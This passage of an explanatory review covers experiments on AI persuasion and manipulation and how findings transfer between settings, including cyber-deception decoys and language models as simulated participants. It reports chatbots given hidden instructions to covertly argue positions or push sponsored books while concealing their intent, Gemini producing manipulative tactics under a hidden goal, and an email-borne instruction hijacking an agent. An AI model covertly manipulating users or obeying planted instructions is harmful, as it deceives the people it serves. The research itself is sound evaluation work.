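These claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. A tester who wants to measure deception therefore has to check the claims rather than rely on listeners' impressions.

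In the fourth experiment, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. A donation is stronger evidence of influence than a rating, but it is not evidence of harm, since many donors may have been glad to give.

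When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The experiments used text chats between strangers, and canvassers may do better face to face.

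AI models are also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven models from four developers in two experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### Eight weeks of hints

People in these experiments were paid to discuss a set topic with a partner who was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose assistant that people used for their own purposes. After 3,160 people had used it for four weeks, some of them spent the next eight weeks using a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.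 The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point shift in support is not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The covert effect on the broader measure of attitude is small but statistically significant in a one-sided test.

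The covert assistant rarely had a chance to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. But lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 among people whom the assistant reached with its argument, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

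The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, while some of the covert mentions were weeks old. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. This figure is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group.

Although the assistant was restrained, users rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary version, by about 0.13 points or less on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more minds but lose more customers.

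### A shopping assistant with a sponsor

Covert influence works much better when the conversation is already about the decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

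| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6 percent of people reported any bias. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books made them better at identifying the promotion, but did not significantly reduce how often they chose a sponsored book.

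The hidden agenda clearly changed choices, but it is harder to say whether it harmed anyone. The sponsored books were a random selection, so on average they were no worse than the others. After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot.

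Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as evidence that people valued the books they were persuaded to choose. But the test measures only whether a book is worth more than a dollar to someone. A person who would have enjoyed another book twice as much might still keep the one the chatbot promoted.

This result probably differs from that of the basic-income study because of both the setting and the stakes. Every shopper was about to choose a book, had asked for advice and may not have cared much which one they got. An operator who asks an assistant about every alarm is in a similar position, but has more reason to check the advice.

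### A developer tests its own model

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind evaluated Gemini 3 Pro, measuring how often the model tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. By this definition, an attempt is a harm in itself, whatever the person does next.

The evaluation consisted of nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive or invent facts. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers then measured changes in belief and asked people to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or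 giving up part of a bonus.

Counting a model's manipulative replies is a poor way to predict how many people it will influence. In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, and 8.8 percent did when it was given only the goal. But the extra manipulation usually made no significant difference to the results. On policy, the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did under both sets of instructions, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour.

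Success in one area didn't predict success in another. The model had its largest effects on investment decisions and its smallest on health. In the health studies, the version with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already held.

Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities because, for ethical reasons, they could not let people come to real harm. They also counted it as a success when Gemini persuaded someone with good arguments. The results therefore show that Gemini changed people's beliefs and choices, but not how much harm it would do outside the experiment.

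The researchers also generated conversations with simulated people, where the model used manipulative tactics more often than with real people. They attribute the difference to how simulated people behave. Testing with simulated people can therefore misrepresent how a model behaves, as well as how well it succeeds at influencing people.

### Ability and disposition

None of these experiments shows that a model would try to manipulate people if left to itself. Researchers told the models what to argue for, and sometimes how. Even the 8.8 percent figure for Gemini comes from a model with a hidden goal in its instructions. Li and colleagues found that their safety-trained models struggled to conceal information. To speed up the search, they had another model score how well each message hid the truth, and the sender revised the message.

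A researcher could test a model's disposition to manipulate by giving it an ordinary task in which manipulation would help, without suggesting it, and counting how often the model manipulates. A low count would suggest that the model seldom manipulates unprompted, but the people who deploy it could still instruct it to. Salvi and colleagues changed the instructions of five commercial and open models to make them promote products covertly, and any company that runs a chatbot can do the same. When the deployer is the attacker, the model's ability to manipulate and its willingness to follow instructions matter more than what it would do unprompted.

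## When findings carry over to another setting

Salvi and colleagues' shopping assistant got most people to choose a sponsored book, while Velez and colleagues' covert assistant hardly changed anyone's view of basic income. Either result alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the other. To reuse a result about influence, a tester has to know which conditions it depended on and check whether they hold in the new setting.

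### What has to stay the same

For a finding to carry over, the defender's decision rule has to stay the same, because most ploys exploit one particular way of deciding. In the server example, ten staged false alarms misled an operator who remembered only the average loss from each response. An operator who instead added those ten alarms to the log would find that 16 of 124 alarms (12.9 percent) were real, and would still shut the server down.

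For a finding to carry over, the attacker must also have the same channel to the defender. Changing a log has no effect on an operator who never reads it, and an instruction hidden in an email can hijack an AI agent only if the agent reads email.

Testers have to consider the stakes and the attacker's budget together. When an attack on a running server cost $90,000, the operator's threshold was 10 percent and the attacker had to relabel five real alarms. If the same attack cost $190,000, the threshold would be 5 percent and the attacker would have to relabel 11. A test that allowed ten changes would find the server vulnerable in the first case and safe in the second. Reusing a value of λ from another setting causes a similar problem, because λ depends on the size of the payoffs.

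Whether a finding carries over also depends on the mix of people or models in each setting. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a learner model had a weaker effect on people than on the model, and attacks that beat a weak language model often fail on a strong one. A different mix is the easiest change to correct for if the original study reported results separately for each group.

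### Reweighting for a different mix

Suppose a ploy fools 80 percent of novices and 30 percent of experts. In a test group that is 90 percent novices, it fools

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 percent.

A workplace where only 20 percent of the staff are novices should expect

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 percent.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

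where the sum runs over the groups z. Here x is the ploy, y is the event that it succeeds, and do(x) means that the experimenter imposed the ploy instead of waiting for people to come across it. The star marks the new setting. The success rates for each group come from the experiment, and the group sizes come from the new setting, so the workplace only has to count its novices and experts. In Pearl and Bareinboim's own example, a researcher uses a trial in Los Angeles to predict a treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average.

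The formula can still give an imprecise estimate. If the test group had 100 people, including ten experts, and the ploy fooled three of the experts, the 95 percent confidence interval for experts runs from 7 to 65 percent. The workplace's rate could then be between 21 and 68 percent. The range is this wide because the test included few experts, who make up most of the workplace.

### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

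The formula assumes that the ploy works equally well on a given group in both settings. This assumption can fail if experts receive a different version of the ploy. An attacker who knows that most of the staff are experts might write to them about a project they are working on. If that version fools 60 percent of experts, the workplace's rate is 64 percent instead of 40 percent.

Reweighting can also fail when researchers group people by a rough sign of expertise, such as job title. Suppose a ploy fools 80 percent of novices and 30 percent of experts, and all junior staff are novices in both the test group and the workplace. In the test group, 90 percent of senior staff are experts, so the ploy fools 35 percent of senior staff. The workplace promotes people for long service, so only half of its senior staff are experts, and the ploy fools 55 percent of them. If 80 percent of the workplace's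 staff are senior, reweighting by title predicts that the ploy will fool 44 percent of staff, but the true rate is 60 percent.

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with language skills, which can indicate age. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without reweighting if New Yorkers learn these skills younger but the two cities have the same age distribution. It may need adjusting if the age distributions differ. A researcher cannot tell which case applies from data on language skills alone.

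Reweighting can also mislead when the ploy changes the share of people in each group. Suppose it fools 20 percent of suspicious people and 90 percent of unsuspicious ones. If 10 percent of the staff are suspicious on an ordinary day, reweighting predicts a rate of 83 percent. But if the ploy itself makes half of the staff suspicious, the rate is 55 percent, assuming that the success rates within the two groups carry over. The formula also leaves out conversations between colleagues, so the prediction could be far too high if one expert spots the ploy and warns everyone.

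Pearl and Bareinboim decide whether a finding carries over by drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking every mechanism that might differ between the settings. A researcher who leaves a mechanism unmarked assumes that it is the same in both settings, and has to defend that assumption. If every mechanism might differ, the researcher can't conclude anything about the new setting from the experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers usually avoid this exercise and prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

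### From laboratory games to patrols

Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, list airport security, coast guard work, policing and protection against poaching among the successful uses of security games. *Simulations in Cyber-Security* also reports great success, which it attributes to efficient randomisation of security plans. Both papers cite work by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, whose group built many of the deployed systems, so they are not independent evidence of success.

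An agency can check some improvements directly, such as whether a new schedule is harder to predict or puts more guards at valuable targets. These benefits don't depend on a detailed model of human error. According to *Simulations in Cyber-Security*, most of the decision aids modeled attackers as perfectly rational, so their success is not evidence for quantal response or the other models of attackers who make mistakes.

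It is much harder to show that patrols deter attacks. The experiments with eight gates could not measure deterrence, because every player had to attack one. In the field, the main benefit of a good patrol may be that most potential attackers stay away, and nobody can count the attacks they decided not to make.

Serious attacks are also rare. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every ten years on average, and new patrols halve the rate. The chance of five years without an attack is 61 percent under the old patrols and 78 percent under the new ones. Five years without an attack would therefore increase by a factor of only about 1.3 the odds that the new patrols work. Even a clear fall in attacks might mean only that the attackers had moved to another airport.

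Poaching happens often enough to measure, but rangers can count only the snares they find. Suppose poachers set 100 snares and rangers find 20 percent of them. After patrols improve, poachers set only 60 and rangers find 40 percent of those. The number found rises from 20 to 24, although poaching has fallen by 40 percent. Rangers could distinguish a change in poaching from a change in detection by planting dummy snares to measure how many they miss. They would also need to try the new patrols in randomly chosen areas and watch neighbouring areas in case the poachers move.

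### From psychology to skilled hackers

Many experiments on biased decisions use students or online workers who make simple choices. To find out whether skilled hackers are also open to influence, researchers have recruited them to attack test networks. In these experiments, the network's owner tries to influence the hackers, which reverses the usual roles.

The Tularosa study recruited 139 professional red-teamers, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them. Each person spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. Some copies also had 50 decoys, which looked real to a scan but could not be broken into. The researchers told some people in both groups, with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

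The table gives averages per person. EternalBlue is a well-known way to break into Windows machines, and the researchers had deliberately left some machines open to it.

| Group | People | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines | Successful exploits reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
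| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys significantly reduced both measures. They also wasted attackers' effort, since 52 percent of the commands that included a machine's address used a decoy's. However, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested many measures and left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so individual results may look stronger than they are.

A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some people who received one blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist. When decoys were present, people who had been warned made the least progress with EternalBlue. A defender who learned from the decoy groups that warnings help could therefore find that they help less on a network without decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the warning did not work alone because the simulated network had few of the faults and oddities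 that a hacker might mistake for a trap.

The wording of the warning may also matter. People who knew only that there might be deception triggered their first decoy alert after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for people without a warning. Some of those warned seem to have looked for the deception. In a pilot study, telling hackers specifically to expect decoys slowed their first actions. The pilot work included a case study, described by USENIX, that followed one three-person team through four tests on a live research network, about six months apart. That setting was more realistic, but a single team can't show how hackers in general would respond.

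The Tularosa study also differs from a real attack. More than half of the participants said that their usual jobs last a week or more, and nobody faced punishment for being noticed. Turner, Guidetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, offer a reason why time might matter. They base a hacker's decision to attack a possible decoy on the quantity

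(B − S) − R(E − D),

where B is the belief that the target is worth attacking, S is scepticism, R is the amount of reconnaissance, E is experience with deception and D is the quality of the decoy. A positive value favours an attack.

Suppose B − S is 0.2 and D is 0.5. With little reconnaissance (R = 0.25), the value is 0.275 for a novice with E at 0.2 and 0.1 for an expert with E at 0.9, so both attack the decoy. With thorough reconnaissance (R = 1), the values are 0.5 and −0.2, so only the novice attacks it. If the model is right, a one-day test could overstate how well decoys fool experts who have weeks for reconnaissance. Turner and colleagues have yet to test the model on people.

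In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), Beltz, Chen and colleagues went beyond decoys and planted lures meant to trigger particular biases. Sixty-one people who had passed a hacking skills test spent two days trying to steal data from a simulated small business. Its network had 38 machines, 13 of them on the only complete route to the best-protected data. One lure was a set of accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator powers. Another was a notes file with login details that offered a quick but risky way forward.

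The lures diverted people from the route. In the second round with lures, participants aimed 49.5 percent of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 67.8 percent in the control group (p = 0.003). The control group also got further into the network, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.0495), and most people never got past the second of 12 stages. The groups took part in different months, with the control group in late 2024, between the two groups that faced lures, so other changes between sessions may have contributed to the differences.

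It is less clear that the lures worked by exploiting the intended biases. The false administrator accounts did not detectably change how often people interacted with such accounts or how soon they tried to gain more powers. The researchers also treated loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, in conflicting ways. They expected it to push people towards the risky login details, but their bias-detection software counted a preference for low-risk actions as a sign of it. The experiment is better evidence that well-placed lures waste hackers' time than that a particular bias is the reason, so it gives little guidance on designing a different lure.

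In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) searched the GAMBiT records for ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In the classic example, whether they are betting on red or black, people prefer to draw from an urn with 50 balls of each colour over one with an unknown mixture. A hacker with this bias might attack a well-documented Windows server and avoid a custom-built program.

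Carney and colleagues' model analysed 1,583 observations of 29 people and estimated the probability of ambiguity aversion at 21 percent on average. An existing model gave loss aversion an average probability of 44 percent. The researchers compared the two models only with each other and had little data to guide their choice of settings for the new one, so the scores don't establish which bias affected the hackers. They also didn't try to influence anyone. Carney and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion looked weak because participants lost little more than time when an attack failed. They propose an experiment in which a failed attack on an unfamiliar system could get a hacker detected and thrown off the network.

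### From one game to another

A model of how people think should carry over better than a record of what they did in one game. Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016) tested this in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* by publishing a model's predictions before comparing them with people's choices. The model keeps one running score for how trustworthy the other player has been and another for the need to build trust. These scores determine whether it learns to benefit both players, only the other player, or itself at the other player's expense.

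Researchers originally fitted the model to pairs of people playing two games. In the new version of the first game, Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 1 if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 4, and the cooperator loses 4. In the second game, Chicken, each player loses 4 if both defect, and a lone cooperator loses only 1. Players do best in Chicken by taking turns to defect, which earns each player 1.5 per round on average.

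In the new experiment, 320 online workers played two games of 50 rounds each, in 16 conditions. The researchers told them they were playing another person, but their partners were computer programs. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.66, compared with 0.87 on the data used to build the model. The typical error rose from 9 to 19 percentage points.

The average includes some conditions in which the model failed completely. Correlations in the 16 conditions ranged from −0.03 to 0.96, and the five lowest were all in conditions that began with Chicken. The model and the participants played that first game differently, and what they learned from it affected the second. The four highest correlations all involved a partner that defected often, which left less variation in people's behaviour to predict. Collins and colleagues had changed the payoffs, the number of rounds,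 the partners and some of the game orders, so the drop in accuracy can't be traced to one change. In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, Collins and Juvina (2021) later applied the model to a game with several possible partners, to test its prediction that people sometimes need to trust too much or too little for a while.

A model can also fail within the same game if the opponent changes strategy. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes methods that prepare for an opponent who switches between a few known strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. If the opponent adds a new strategy, these methods respond badly to most later changes. Other methods learn new strategies as they appear and recognise old ones when they return, but they don't account for an opponent who reasons about the learner.

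The server's log shows 20 attacks in 1,000 nights. If the attacker starts striking one night in five, the next 30 nights will add about six attacks, but the log's overall rate will rise only from 2 to 2.5 percent. An operator who looked only at the last 30 nights would see a rate of 20 percent and shut the server down. But an attacker who knew the operator did this could bring that rate back to zero by not attacking for 30 nights.

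One way to adapt is to keep estimating how deeply the opponent reasons. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* describes a model that does this in games such as rock, paper, scissors. If rock is the obvious choice for a level-0 player, a level-1 player chooses paper, a level-2 player chooses scissors and a level-3 player chooses rock again, so a single choice of rock can't distinguish level 3 from level 0.

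Veksler and colleagues updated a model of each attacker after every choice. With four possible attacks, the model could predict most people's preferences 40 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess. This accuracy may not last if attackers find out that the defender is predicting their choices, since they could establish a pattern and then break it when it matters.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

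Simulated participants are cheap, and researchers can expose them to manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. Simulated participants can also match individuals fairly well on a familiar task. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024) used records of 297 people judging whether emails were phishing, and of others playing attackers in a computer security game. A Llama model imitated individuals better than the alternatives, but it had been retrained on such records and given the person's own past decisions, so it needed human data from the task it was simulating. The alternatives included GPT-3.5 without retraining, whose existing knowledge did not always help.

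A language model may also need help to reason as people do. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), an agent built on a language model played rock, paper, scissors much as people do, but only with an added component for reasoning about the opponent. The agent mainly struggled to come up with the right explanation of the opponent's moves. When the researchers supplied the correct strategy, or a list that included it, the agent did almost perfectly against all but the most complex opponent. Generating more guesses from the same model didn't solve the problem.

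Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a varied group of people. If a ploy fools a language model in 600 of 1,000 runs, the tester knows the model's rate to within about 3 percentage points. The rate for people could still be 30 percent or 80 percent, and more runs would not help the tester estimate it. In Zhang and colleagues' two-planet task, for example, most of the models were easier to steer than people.

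Older kinds of simulated participant have similar limits. In *Assessing the Influence of Different Types of Probing on Adversarial Decision-Making*, Sayed, Khan and colleagues (2023) simulated attackers with a model of learning from past experience. Attackers could probe servers for decoys before choosing one to attack. The simulated attackers skipped probing 16 to 20 percent of the time, while people never did. Yet changing the cost of probing had little effect on how often either group attacked. A simulation can match the effect of one change while getting the underlying behaviour wrong, so it may not reliably predict the effect of a different change.

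Findings from simulations are more likely to carry over when real people make the decisions and only their opponent is simulated. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, people responded to how often an opponent switched choices in much the same way whether the opponent was simulated or human. Simulated defenders are useful for screening many possible ploys before testing the most promising ones on people, though the screening could miss a ploy that works on people but not on the model.

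### Checks before reusing a finding

- Compare the exact wording, timing and channel of the ploy in the two settings. The two versions of the decoy warning seem to have had opposite effects on how quickly hackers acted.
- Recalculate the defender's threshold with the new costs, then work out how large a budget the attacker would need to push the defender across it.
- Find out how many people in the study resemble those in the new setting. An overall sample of 100 is little help if only ten of them do.
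- Make sure that any groups used for reweighting mean the same thing in both places and existed before the ploy began.
- Check whether participants could stay away, get caught or learn from earlier attempts, and whether the real targets can.
- Write down a prediction and run a small trial. If reweighting predicts 40 percent, a trial with 50 people should give a result between about 26 and 54 percent. A result of 64 percent would be strong evidence that more than the mix of people had changed.
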